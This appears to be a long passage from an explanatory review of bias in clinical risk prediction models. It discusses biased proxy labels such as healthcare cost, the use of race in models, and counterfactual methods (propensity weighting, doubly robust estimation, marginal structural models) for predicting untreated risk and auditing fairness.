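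None of the four strategies is well suited to comparing hospitals. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 severe patients, all from group B, and 240 of them die. A model of current care that includes group membership predicts 240 deaths, so the observed-to-expected ratio is 1 and the hospital's care looks normal. A model of equal-care risk predicts 112 deaths, so the ratio is 2.1, which shows that patients are dying for lack of treatment. But equal-care risk can be unfair to a hospital if its patients die more often because of poverty or other causes that the hospital does not control and the model leaves out.

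Developers often choose an estimand without realising it. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 16 models that predicted death among dialysis patients. For five models, developers stopped following patients when they received a transplant, which amounts to the hypothetical strategy, but did not explain what this meant for the predictions. For three, they counted deaths after transplant, for another three they excluded patients who later had one, and for the remaining five they did not report how they handled transplants. A doctor comparing two of these models could conclude that one was more pessimistic, when in fact they predicted different risks. Estimating untreated risk also requires strong assumptions about why doctors treated some patients and not others, which the next section covers.

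### When accurate records answer the wrong question

In *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, Tal (2023) uses the term *target specification bias* for a mismatch between the outcome in the data and the outcome that decision makers have in mind. In the pneumonia project, doctors wanted to know who would die if all patients received care of the same quality, but the records showed who died after asthma patients had received more care than others.

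The deaths were counted correctly, so better record-keeping would not have helped. Ending discrimination would not have helped either, because doctors were right to give asthma patients more care. Tal argues that developers overestimate a model's accuracy when they check it only against the records. The 11.2% prediction for severe patients in group A matches the records exactly.

The same problem affects diagnosis. Tal notes that Black patients in the US typically receive a skin cancer diagnosis at a later stage, so early cancers in Black patients may be under-represented among biopsies. Even if every biopsy result is correct, a model trained on them predicts who gets a diagnosis under current practice, while doctors want to know what a timely, accurate test would find. Testing can also inflate apparent risk. Paulus and Kent give the example of affluent communities, which have higher recorded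 rates of thyroid and breast cancer because they get more testing. A model that uses these records to target screening could direct even more screening to people who already get too much.

Tal proposes judging accuracy against the outcome that decision makers have in mind. That outcome has to be defined more precisely than "the same quality of care". If the hypothetical hospital treated half of all patients regardless of illness, 24% of severe and 9% of mild patients would die. If it treated everyone, 8% and 3% would die. Both policies treat patients equally, and severe patients are at higher risk under both, but the death rates are three times as high under the first. Nobody can observe these hypothetical outcomes, so a developer who reports accuracy against them has to rely on causal assumptions.

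### When is a proxy label biased?

The *label* is the outcome that a developer trains a model to predict. When developers can't measure the true outcome directly, they use a related variable, called a *proxy label*. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D’Amour and Pfohl, 2024) uses causal graphs to define when a proxy is biased. The criterion depends on the direction of the arrow between the proxy and the true outcome.

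Often the true outcome causes the proxy, as illness causes medical bills. The proxy is then unbiased if, among people with the same true outcome, it does not depend on group membership. A recorded diagnosis of kidney disease is biased in this sense if doctors test one group less often. In other cases, the proxy causes the true outcome, as high blood pressure can cause a stroke. The proxy is then unbiased if, among people with the same proxy value, the true outcome does not depend on group membership. Blood pressure would be a biased proxy for stroke if one group had more strokes at the same pressure because it received worse treatment.

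The choice among these definitions can change the result of a fairness audit. A common audit checks whether patients with the same risk score have the same average outcome in each group. A model can pass this audit and still be biased, because a model that fits a biased label more closely also reproduces more of its bias. In simulations, Mhasawade and colleagues trained models on a biased proxy for the true outcome, with group membership as a predictor. The models passed the audit when it used the proxy as the outcome, but failed when it used the true outcome.

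An unbiased proxy can reveal the problem but cannot always rule it out. If the true outcome causes the proxy, and two groups with the same score differ on the proxy, they must also differ on the true outcome. Finding no difference on the proxy is weaker evidence, because noise can hide one. In the simulations, the noisier of two unbiased proxies showed a smaller gap. Mhasawade and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs at least one unbiased proxy, and that identifying it requires knowing how the data arose.

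### The algorithm that predicted cost

The best-known biased label comes from a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for care management, which gives people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling others above the 55th percentile.

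The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, without using race as an input. It did this about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, care in that year cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of conditions. Cost therefore fails the criterion for an unbiased proxy, because it depends on race at the same level of illness.

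The number of conditions is an imperfect measure of illness because it includes only those that doctors have diagnosed. If Black patients received less testing, they were even sicker than the count suggests. Laboratory results and vital signs supported the finding. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This swap used patients' actual illness, which no algorithm can know in advance. To see what a different label could achieve in practice, the researchers trained three new models, all without race:

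| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, which still accounted for much of the spending. Doctors had corrected little of the bias. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if they had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

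The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Some improvement was to be expected, because the new label included health and the measure of bias was a count of health problems. The result also does not show whether patients became healthier. But the manufacturer kept the same predictors and training process, so the result is strong evidence that the choice of label caused most of the bias.

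Even with a better label, predicting illness does not identify which patients would benefit most from the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Testing that assumption requires estimating the effect of treatment for patients with different needs.

### Should group membership stay in the model?

The cost algorithm was biased without using race, so leaving race out does not make a model fair. But adding race can make matters worse. Mhasawade and colleagues trained models to predict cost on a synthetic copy of the hospital's data. Without race, White patients cost more than Black patients with the same score. With race, the costs were equal at the 55th percentile, so an auditor looking only at cost would have approved the change. But the gap in chronic conditions between Black and White patients with the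 same score widened, because the health system spends less on Black patients and the model used race to lower their scores.

The strongest argument for removing group membership is that, when the label reflects past treatment, group membership helps the model predict that treatment, and using the model to allocate care perpetuates the inequality. The hospital admission model that Licoppe and colleagues tested carries the same risk.

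Paulus and Kent make the strongest case for keeping race in a model. They call a decision *polar* if everyone would want a high score, or everyone a low one, and *non-polar* if a patient wants an accurate score. Rationing organs or places in a programme is polar, and they oppose using race for it. Choosing whether to take a statin is non-polar, because a patient gains nothing from a risk estimate that is too high or too low. If race predicts the outcome in ways that the other variables do not capture, leaving it out makes such estimates less accurate. This often harms minority patients most, because a model without race mainly reflects the majority.

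Including group membership in a model can also compensate for poor records. Suppose that 20% of people in each of two groups have had heart disease, and that the records show 90% of these cases in one group but only 50% in the other. Among people with no recorded heart disease, about 2% of the well-recorded group have actually had it, compared with 11% of the other. A model that ignores group membership will give both the same risk and so underestimate it for the group with poorer records. With group membership included, the model can learn the difference, provided that later heart attacks are equally well recorded in both groups.

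Paulus and Kent recommend adding group membership when a model is poorly calibrated for one group, except when the label is biased, in which case the model needs a better label instead. Their argument therefore does not apply to the cost algorithm. The argument for removing group membership is weak when the outcome is reliable and the decision is non-polar.

The choice of risk also determines how a model should use group membership. In the hypothetical hospital, a model that predicts risk under current care needs group membership to be accurate, while untreated risk depends only on severity. To estimate risk under equal care, developers need group membership in the training data to learn how doctors treated group A, but the predictions do not depend on a patient's group. Developers could fit a model with group membership and then enter "A" for everyone. This works only because group membership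 affects death solely through care. If the groups also differed in biology or exposure, entering "A" for everyone would erase real differences in risk. Path-specific methods, which a later section explains, separate the effect of care from these other effects.

Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Context is all you need*, propose six questions for deciding whether a characteristic such as race or income may influence a recommendation by a clinical AI system:

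- **Mechanism:** can anyone name a way in which the characteristic affects the outcome, such as inheritance, exposure or a lack of resources?
- **Counterfactual survival:** would the association remain if discriminatory care and unsupported assumptions about the group disappeared?
- **Substitutability:** is there a more direct measurement, such as a laboratory test, that carries the same information?
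- **Specificity:** if the mechanism works through a finding in the individual patient, has anyone checked for that finding?
- **Anchoring:** does a current guideline or a sound epidemiological estimate support the difference?
- **Direction of harm:** does using the characteristic expand care or restrict it, and what is the cost of an error each way?

Gorenshtein and colleagues contrast two associations with race. Sickle cell disease is more common in Black patients because of inheritance, so this association would remain if discrimination ended. It may justify testing, but the test result should then be used instead of race. Black patients also receive less pain relief because of false beliefs among clinicians, and this difference would disappear if discrimination ended. A model trained only to predict cannot distinguish the two, because both are associations in its data.

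The rubric is a proposal that has not been tested in experiments, and it is hard to apply to the heart disease example. The extra risk among people with no recorded disease exists because one group had poorer care, so it fails the test of counterfactual survival. Yet ignoring it would deny that group preventive treatment. Asking patients about their medical history, as the question about substitutability suggests, could resolve this. Where that is impossible, the rubric's questions give conflicting answers. Gorenshtein and colleagues do not add up the answers to reach a verdict, and would have the system show the clinician the disagreement.

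### Does removing race change what happens to patients?

*A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) used UTICalc to test whether a fairer prediction leads to a fairer result. UTICalc estimates the chance that a feverish child under two has a urinary tract infection. If the estimate reaches 2%, the calculator recommends taking a urine sample through a catheter. The 2018 version used race, which the 2022 version replaced with the duration of the fever and any history of urinary infection.

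The researchers first compared the share of infected children flagged by the versions with and without race. Removing race reduced the gap between Black and non-Black children from 44 percentage points to 14. The researchers then built a decision tree covering catheters, antibiotics and later hospital visits, and gave each possible result a value between 0 and 1. The average value hardly changed, at 0.9504 with race and 0.9499 without. The difference in value between the groups fell from 0.015 to 0.007, which was not statistically significant.

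Many individual decisions did change. Of 112 Black children, 27 gained a recommendation for a catheter and 7 lost one. Of 180 other children, 8 gained one and 35 lost one. Anderson and colleagues conclude that equal predictive performance need not produce equal outcomes.

The principle is sound, but this study is weak evidence that removing race made no difference to patients. The study took its values from bills, such as $900 or $1,300 for an emergency visit, and did not directly count pain or lasting kidney damage. It counted a missed infection only as the cost of another visit and a course of antibiotics. The researchers also calculated the expected results from the models' predictions. If the older version underestimated infection in Black children, the calculation would also have underestimated the harm of missing those infections. Recalibrating the predictions gave similar averages,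 but with fewer than 300 children, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Because the new version also gained two predictors, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of removing race.

Other US tools have changed in similar ways. Floyd, Pillai and Artiga (2026) report in *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* that race was removed from the main equations for kidney function (2021) and lung function (2023), and from a calculator for the chance of a vaginal birth after a caesarean (2021). PREVENT, a cardiovascular risk calculator from 2023, omits race and predicts at least as well as the equations it replaced. This weakens the claim that accurate risk models need race, at least where developers can find other good predictors.

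The change is far from complete. Floyd and colleagues cite a 2025 count of 42 risk calculators, five laboratory tests, 15 medications and one therapy that still took race into account in some way. The National Cancer Institute's breast cancer calculator uses race. For The Record, a trade magazine, cites a study in which only seven of 48 calculators had dropped it. McGovern (2026) reports in *From Equation to Equity* that even the new kidney equation has spread unevenly between health systems.

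Supporters of removing race often point to equations that estimate kidney function. The old equation gave Black patients a higher estimate than others with the same blood creatinine, which could delay diagnosis and access to a transplant. Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that the science became more accurate once race was removed, partly citing the wider use of cystatin C, a blood protein that depends less on muscle mass than creatinine does. That evidence supports replacing race with a better measurement more than it supports removing race without a replacement. Kidney equations also estimate current kidney function, so their success does not show how removing race would affect a model that predicts outcomes shaped by past treatment.

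The effects of the new lung equations depend on the decision they are used for. The older versions set a lower normal level of lung function for Black people, so they could classify a Black patient's damaged lungs as normal. Floyd and colleagues cite a study estimating that the new equations would raise disability payments to Black veterans with lung disease by 17% and double the number of Black adults whom lung tests disqualify from firefighting.

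## How can a model be corrected when treatment changed the outcomes it learned from?

In the hypothetical hospital, 40% of severe patients would die without treatment, but a model fitted to everyone's records predicts 11.2% for group A and 24% for group B. To recover the 40%, developers have to estimate how many of the treated patients would have died without treatment. No record contains that outcome, so they have to use the outcomes of untreated patients who were otherwise similar.

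### Dropping the treated patients

In the hypothetical hospital, fitting the model to untreated patients alone works only if the model includes severity. Suppose the developers leave severity out, perhaps because the doctors who will use the model cannot measure it. With 100 mild and 100 severe patients in each group, the untreated patients are 90 mild and 10 severe in group A, and 90 mild and 50 severe in group B. About 17.5% of the untreated patients in group A die, compared with 23.9% in group B. If the hospital treated nobody, 27.5% of patients would die in each group. The model therefore underestimates the untreated risk in both groups, more so in group A, which receives better care, and predicts a difference between them that does not exist.

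Developers can instead keep all the patients, add treatment as a predictor and set it to "no" when predicting a new patient's risk. This has the same weakness, because the model still learns about untreated risk from patients whom doctors chose not to treat. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that fitting the PREDICT model only to people who were not taking blood pressure tablets would have given the same misleadingly low risk of about 8% as changing the entry for tablets to "no".

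Entering "no" for treatment gives a patient's untreated risk only if adjusting for the other predictors removes all confounding, the selection of patients created no collider bias, and the treatment affected none of those predictors. Developers usually choose predictors for accuracy, so a model will rarely meet these conditions by chance.

Predictors that are consequences of treatment are easy to overlook. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a model that predicted death from COVID-19, fitted to the records of more than 17 million adults in the UK, in which current smokers appeared to be at lower risk than non-smokers. The model also included respiratory disease, which smoking causes, so it attributed some of the harm of smoking to the disease. Non-smokers with respiratory disease are also more likely than smokers with it to have another cause, such as a genetic one, which may itself raise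 the risk of death. The model's developers warned against a causal reading, but France almost excluded smokers from its policy of shielding vulnerable people.

### Three assumptions

In the formulas below, D is 1 for a treated patient and 0 for an untreated one, Y is 1 if the outcome occurred, and x stands for the patient's recorded characteristics. Y⁰ is the outcome the patient would have without treatment, and Y¹ the outcome with it. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Estimating untreated risk from records requires three assumptions, which Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, state as follows:

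| Assumption | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| No unmeasured confounding | Y⁰ ⊥ D, given x | Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, those whom doctors treated would have had the same untreated risk as the others |
| Overlap | P(D = 1 given x) < 1 | Every kind of patient had some chance of going untreated |
| Consistency | Y = D × Y¹ + (1 − D) × Y⁰ | The recorded outcome is the one that goes with the treatment the patient actually had |

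Together, they turn a quantity that nobody can observe into one that the records contain:

P(Y⁰ = 1 given x) = P(Y⁰ = 1 given x, D = 0) = P(Y = 1 given x, D = 0)

The first step assumes no unmeasured confounding, and the second assumes consistency. Overlap guarantees that there are untreated patients from whom to estimate the last term.

Unmeasured confounding is usually the greatest threat, and developers cannot detect it from the data. According to van Geloven and colleagues, only the people who made the treatment decisions can say whether the records include their reasons. A later section covers what developers can do when the records leave those reasons out.

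Overlap fails when a guideline calls for treating everyone above some threshold. It can also fail over time. If all patients with a certain characteristic start treatment within a year, the records contain no information about their untreated risk beyond that year, so developers may have to predict over a shorter period. Consistency fails if people would behave differently in a world without the treatment, for example by eating more carefully because they cannot get statins.

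A randomised trial satisfies the first two assumptions by design, so developers can use ordinary prediction methods on its data. But trials are often small and exclude many of the patients doctors see in practice.

### Weighting, modelling and combining the two

*Inverse-propensity weighting* makes the untreated patients resemble the whole population. If doctors leave only one in ten patients of a certain kind untreated, that patient stands for all ten and should count ten times. With e(x) as the propensity, the probability that a patient with characteristics x receives treatment, the estimate is:

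Untreated risk = average over all patients of (1 − D) × Y ÷ (1 − e(x))

The formula works because a share 1 − e(x) of patients with characteristics x go untreated, and a proportion P(Y⁰ = 1 given x) of these untreated patients have the outcome. The average of (1 − D) × Y among all patients with characteristics x is therefore (1 − e(x)) × P(Y⁰ = 1 given x). Dividing by 1 − e(x) gives their risk without treatment, and averaging over all patients gives the population's risk without treatment.

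Weighting corrects the model that leaves out severity. In each group, the 90 untreated mild patients are weighted to count as 100. The untreated severe patients also count as 100, because each of the 10 in group A has a weight of 10 and each of the 50 in group B has a weight of 2. The weighted deaths in each group are then 15 among mild patients and 40 among severe patients, or 27.5% of 200. Developers can therefore use severity to calculate the weights, then fit a weighted model without it.

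Developers can instead fit an *outcome model*, m(x), to the untreated patients, use it to predict what would have happened to everyone without treatment, and average the predictions. This avoids modelling the doctors' decisions. But if doctors nearly always treated certain kinds of patients, the model has to extrapolate to them from patients who were different.

A *doubly robust* estimator combines the two:

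Untreated risk = average over all patients of m(x) + (1 − D) × (Y − m(x)) ÷ (1 − e(x))

The second part corrects the prediction using the outcome model's weighted errors among untreated patients. Suppose the outcome model predicts a 30% risk for the 100 severe patients in group A, when the true risk is 40%. It predicts three deaths among the ten untreated patients, but four die. With a weight of 10, the extra death adds 10 percentage points, which brings the estimate to the correct 40%. If the outcome model is right but the weights are 5 instead of 10, the errors average zero, so the estimate is still correct. If both are wrong, the estimate is 35%. Either the outcome model or the model that produces the weights has to be right, and neither can compensate for an unmeasured confounder.

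Coston and colleagues prefer doubly robust estimation, partly because its estimates approach the truth faster when developers use flexible machine-learning methods. Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2022), in *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*, prefer weighting. They argue that doctors base treatment on well-known combinations of variables, whereas the biology behind an outcome is much harder to model. If the outcome model is wrong, a doubly robust estimate depends on the propensity model as much as a weighted one does. Their argument is persuasive when treatment follows a protocol, but weaker when doctors rely on their impression of the patient.

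### Good care makes the estimate less certain

Both groups in the hypothetical hospital give the right answer for severe patients, but not with the same precision:

| Severe patients | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100 |
| Untreated | 10 | 50 |
| Deaths among the untreated | 4 | 20 |
| Weight of each untreated patient | 10 | 2 |
| Weighted deaths | 40 | 40 |
| Estimated untreated risk | 40% | 40% |
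| Standard error | about 15 points | about 7 points |

The standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ number untreated), so the estimate is less certain for group A, where better care left fewer patients untreated. A 95% confidence interval would run from about 10% to 70% in group A and from 26% to 54% in group B. One more death among the untreated would raise the estimate by 10 points in group A but only 2 in group B. About one time in six, chance alone would produce an estimate of 20% or less for group A, and a doctor might conclude that these patients hardly need treatment. The hospital would need records of 500 severe patients in group A to match the precision for group B.

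Developers could pool the 60 untreated severe patients across the two groups and reduce the standard error to about 6 points. But this assumes that the groups have the same untreated risk, and an auditor often wants to find out whether they do.

Evidence from outside the records can also help. Sperrin, Martin and colleagues (2017), in *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop-in*, mention a method from clinical trials that takes the effect of treatment from other studies. If trials showed that treatment cuts deaths by 80%, the 11.2% death rate in group A would equal the untreated risk multiplied by 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.28. The untreated risk is then 40%, with a standard error of about 11 points instead of 15, because the calculation uses all 100 patients. This requires assuming that treatment works as well in this hospital as it did in the trials.

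Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017), in *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, simulated what happens when the assumptions fail. They tested models of untreated risk on sets of 1,000 patients, some of whom received a treatment that halved the odds of the outcome, and repeated each test 10,000 times. The models were well calibrated for untreated patients, so a correct test would give an observed-to-expected ratio of 1. The last column gives the ratio after dropping the treated patients and weighting the rest, with its standard deviation across repetitions in brackets.

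| Who received treatment | Ignoring treatment | Dropping treated patients | Weighting, then dropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of patients, more often those at high risk | 0.76 | 1.01 | 1.00 (0.13) |
| Three-quarters, more often those at high risk | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 (0.20) |
| Nearly everyone with a risk above 18% | 0.72 | 1.01 | 0.98 (0.44) |
| Half, partly because of a strong unmeasured predictor | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.38 (0.07) |

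Dropping the treated patients gave the right ratio in the first three situations because the models included everything that influenced treatment. But doing so also removed many high-risk patients, so the test gave little information about calibration at high risk. Weighting became less precise as the share of treated patients rose, and it was almost useless when a threshold determined who was treated.

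The last row is the most worrying because ignoring treatment made the model appear to overpredict, but both corrections made it look much worse. The untreated patients had low values of the unmeasured predictor, so few of them had the outcome, and weighting could not adjust for that predictor without data on it. Correcting for treatment can therefore do more harm than ignoring it, and the small standard deviation would not reveal the error.

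### Treatment that starts after the prediction

Some people who are untreated at the start begin treatment later, as happened with statins in QRISK3. Sperrin and colleagues distinguish between a person's risk if they are untreated now but may start treatment later, and their risk if they stay untreated for the whole period, and only the second is the untreated risk.

A small example shows why later treatment needs its own method. Suppose 200 people look identical at the start. A year later, 100 have high cholesterol and an untreated heart attack risk of 30%. The other 100 have normal cholesterol and an untreated risk of 10%. At the start, everyone's untreated risk is therefore 20%. Doctors then give statins to 80 of the people with high cholesterol and 20 of the others.

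Dropping everyone who starts statins leaves 20 people with high cholesterol and 80 with normal cholesterol. These 100 people have 14 heart attacks, so the estimate of 14% is too low. Adding the later cholesterol reading as a predictor doesn't help either, because nobody knows it yet when making the prediction. Weighting the untreated people corrects the estimate. Each one with high cholesterol counts five times and each one with normal cholesterol counts 1.25 times, which gives 40 heart attacks among 200 people, or 20%.

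A *marginal structural model* extends this idea to treatment decisions at many points in time. Developers multiply together one weight for each decision:

Weight = product over all decisions of P(treatment received, given earlier treatment and starting characteristics) ÷ P(treatment received, given earlier treatment and all measurements so far)

"Treatment received" includes no treatment. The denominator of each weight removes the influence of changing measurements on treatment, and the numerator keeps the weights from becoming too large. Developers then fit a weighted model of the outcome, with treatment at each time and the starting characteristics as predictors, so the model still accounts for those characteristics. Setting treatment to "no" at every time gives the untreated risk.

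Sperrin and colleagues tested this on 10,000 simulated patients with one risk factor, such as cholesterol, and two occasions for treatment. In one scenario, half of the patients received treatment on each occasion. Each unit of the risk factor doubled the odds of treatment and raised the odds of the outcome by half, while treatment on each occasion halved the odds of the outcome. The researchers repeated the simulation 1,000 times and tested the models on new patients who never received treatment. If doctors treated everyone with a predicted untreated risk above 40%, the share of patients they treated would be:

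| Model | Patients above the threshold |
|---|---|
| Ignores treatment | 2.9% |
| Fitted to patients untreated at the start | 14.9% |
| Includes treatment at the start as a predictor | 15.1% |
| Marginal structural model | 29.2% |

These figures are for a treatment that did not change the risk factor. Only the marginal structural model was well calibrated for untreated patients. Miscalibration would have caused the model that ignored treatment to miss about nine in ten of the patients who qualified. The AUROC would not have shown the miscalibration, since all four models ranked untreated patients by the same risk factor. The errors were smaller when only 20% of patients received treatment. In a simulated randomised trial where nobody started treatment late, including treatment at the start as a predictor was enough to correct the model.

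The researchers generated data with no unmeasured confounding, so the simulation shows that the method works when its assumptions hold. Real records are messier because staff measure sicker patients more often, and people stop treatment as well as start it. Sperrin and colleagues note that patients take statins for only 18 months on average.

Van Geloven and colleagues applied similar methods to real data on Dutch dialysis patients. They estimated a 50-year-old's risk of death without a transplant in four ways, which gave the range of 59% to 62% quoted earlier. They either stopped following patients at transplant or modelled the effect of the transplant, and did each with and without weights. The weights were based on other illnesses, body mass index and blood calcium, measured every six months. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because all four estimates would be wrong in the same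 direction if surgeons chose patients who were healthier in ways that these measurements missed.

### Testing a model against outcomes that nobody saw

A model that correctly predicts a 40% untreated risk for every severe patient would fail an ordinary audit. In group A, 11.2% of these patients die, so the observed-to-expected ratio is 0.28. In group B, the ratio is 0.6. The auditor would conclude that the model overpredicts, especially for group A. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) explains that this happens whenever one group systematically receives an effective treatment. It defines a model as counterfactually well calibrated if the average difference between Y⁰ (the outcome without treatment) and the predicted risk is zero in every group. Since nobody observes Y⁰ for treated patients, Neher and Wolfson replace it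 with a doubly robust estimate.

The same approach works for other measures of performance. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) describes how to estimate counterfactual measures, which assess how well a model predicts the outcomes patients would have without treatment. The method works however the developers fitted the model, and even if the model is wrong, so an auditor can use the same measures to compare a conventional model with a corrected one.

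Coston and colleagues first made this comparison on 100,000 simulated cases, in two groups with the same untreated risk. Treatment cut the risk by 90% in both, but 71% of one group received it and only 40% of the other. They fitted a conventional model to everyone and a counterfactual model to the untreated cases. The conventional model looked better when judged by observed outcomes, but the counterfactual model was better when judged by the true untreated outcomes, which are known in a simulation. Doubly robust evaluation came closest to the truth, while testing on untreated cases alone was inaccurate.

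The researchers then tested the models on more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The same problem arises here because social workers decide whether to investigate a call, and an investigation can prevent the outcome, which was another referral within six months. Again, the conventional model looked better on observed outcomes and worse under doubly robust evaluation.

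Nobody knows what would have happened without an investigation, so Coston and colleagues also checked whether the models identified children whom social workers later placed outside the home. The counterfactual model had an AUROC of 0.62 for this, and the conventional model 0.48, slightly worse than chance. If social workers investigated the half of calls that each model ranked riskiest, they would reach 73% of these children using the counterfactual model and just over half using the conventional one. This is good evidence that the conventional model rated children as low risk because intervention had helped similar children. It is not conclusive, because placement also reflects social workers' judgement, which may be biased.

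Checking a statin model is harder because people start treatment at different times. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) estimates when each statin user would have had a cardiovascular event without statins, by adjusting the risk that accumulates after the person starts taking them. It then compares the model's predictions with these estimated times. If the adjustment uses the wrong value for the effect of statins, a poor model could look good.

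### Looking fair and being fair

Common fairness measures compare error rates between groups. The *false negative rate* is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model did not flag as high-risk, and the *false positive rate* is the share without the outcome whom it did flag. If the model correctly flags a patient and treatment then prevents the outcome, an ordinary audit counts that patient as a false positive. The counterfactual versions of these rates use Y⁰, the outcome the patient would have had without treatment, so they count the flag as correct.

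Suppose that a model in the hypothetical hospital flags every severe patient and no mild ones, and that each group has equal numbers of both:

| Error rate | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False negatives, observed outcomes | 55% | 37% |
| False positives, observed outcomes | 51% | 47% |
| False negatives, outcomes without treatment | 27% | 27% |
| False positives, outcomes without treatment | 41% | 41% |

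The model flags equally ill patients alike, regardless of group, but on observed outcomes it seems to miss a far larger share of deaths in group A. Treatment prevented most deaths among severely ill patients in group A, so a larger share of the remaining deaths are among mildly ill patients, whom the model does not flag. To close this gap, a developer would have to make the model flag equally ill patients differently depending on their group.

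Coston and colleagues showed this in their simulated data by taking a counterfactual model that was equally accurate in both groups and applying a standard adjustment that equalises error rates on observed outcomes. The error rates in the table use predicted risks instead of a cut-off. The false negative rate is the average of 1 minus the predicted risk among cases with the outcome, and the false positive rate is the average predicted risk among cases without it.

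| Error rate | More-treated group, before | Less-treated group, before | More-treated group, after | Less-treated group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negatives, observed | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| False positives, observed | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| False negatives, without treatment | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| False positives, without treatment | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

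After the adjustment, the model looked perfectly fair on observed outcomes. But among people who would have had the outcome without treatment, it now underestimated risk more for those in the less-treated group. If doctors used it to allocate treatment, that group would again be more likely to go untreated.

Coston and colleagues also proved that equality between groups on observed outcomes guarantees equality on untreated outcomes only under a strict balance condition. For the overall rate of the outcome, for example, the balance condition holds if treatment does not depend on group among people with the same untreated outcome, and neither treatment nor the outcome under treatment differs between groups. Unequal care violates these requirements, and the balance condition can then hold only if several differences happen to cancel out.

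Wastvedt and colleagues applied counterfactual error rates to a model that a health system in the US Midwest had used to decide which patients to transfer to its dedicated COVID-19 hospitals. They used data on 3,519 adults, with transfer as the treatment and readmission or death within 30 days as the outcome. To estimate the false negative rate, they weighted the patients who had the outcome without being transferred and calculated the share the model had not flagged. They compared six groups, defined by age (under 55, or 55 and over) and race (White, Black or other).

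Error rates differed mainly between older and younger patients, with some differences by race within each age group. The racial comparison was imprecise because only 14% of the patients were Black and 7% belonged to other groups. There were too few cases to calculate a confidence interval for the false negative rate of younger Black patients. The researchers also excluded 19 patients whose probability of transfer was above 0.7, which made the weights more stable but left out the patients doctors were most likely to transfer. Counterfactual measures need more data than ordinary ones, which makes them especially hard to estimate for small groups.

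An audit can also miss a problem by comparing the wrong groups. Neher and Wolfson use the data to find the groups, repeatedly dividing patients by the characteristic for which predictions differ most from estimated outcomes without treatment. They applied this method to six models that predicted death after a heart attack, using data from the GUSTO-I trial. The models consistently performed differently across groups defined by age, sex, blood pressure and severity of heart failure. Neher and Wolfson acknowledge that whether such a difference is unfair depends on how doctors use the model.

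### Averaging risk over a chosen treatment policy

Untreated risk makes little sense when everyone receives some treatment. Every intensive care patient gets some monitoring, and every loan has an amount and a duration. For such cases, Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-Binary Treatment Discrimination*, propose predicting each person's outcome under many possible treatments and averaging the results:

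Risk score = Σ π(d) × P(Y = 1 under treatment d, given x and group)

Here d is a possible treatment, and π(d) is the share of people who would receive it under a chosen policy. The policy must not systematically disadvantage any group. Majumdar and colleagues make a simple choice and use the treatments given to the group that historically had more favourable treatment and outcomes.

They developed and tested the method on four datasets of loan applications, and mention medicine only as a possible use. Their results show that generous treatment is not always favourable. In a German dataset, men received larger loans than they would have received as women. They estimated that, on the terms for women, 8% of the men who defaulted would have repaid, while only 1% of the men who repaid would have defaulted. They therefore averaged everyone's risk over the terms that women had received, which lowered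 the estimated risk for men. No one can verify who would have repaid on different terms, so the evidence that these scores are more accurate depends on the causal model.

In the hypothetical hospital, half of all patients in group A receive treatment. If the chosen policy gave every patient the same 50% chance of treatment, the scores would be 24% for severe patients and 9% for mild patients, as calculated earlier. Unlike equal-care risk, these scores rank patients correctly by how ill they are. But they depend on the chosen policy, so they can't replace untreated risk when a doctor is deciding whether to treat.

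Developers can also use a chosen policy to adapt a model to a new setting. *Semiparametric Inference for Counterfactual Regression under Intervention-Driven Shift* (2025) considers predictions for a place where treatment is less available, such as one where only 10% of people have access to it.

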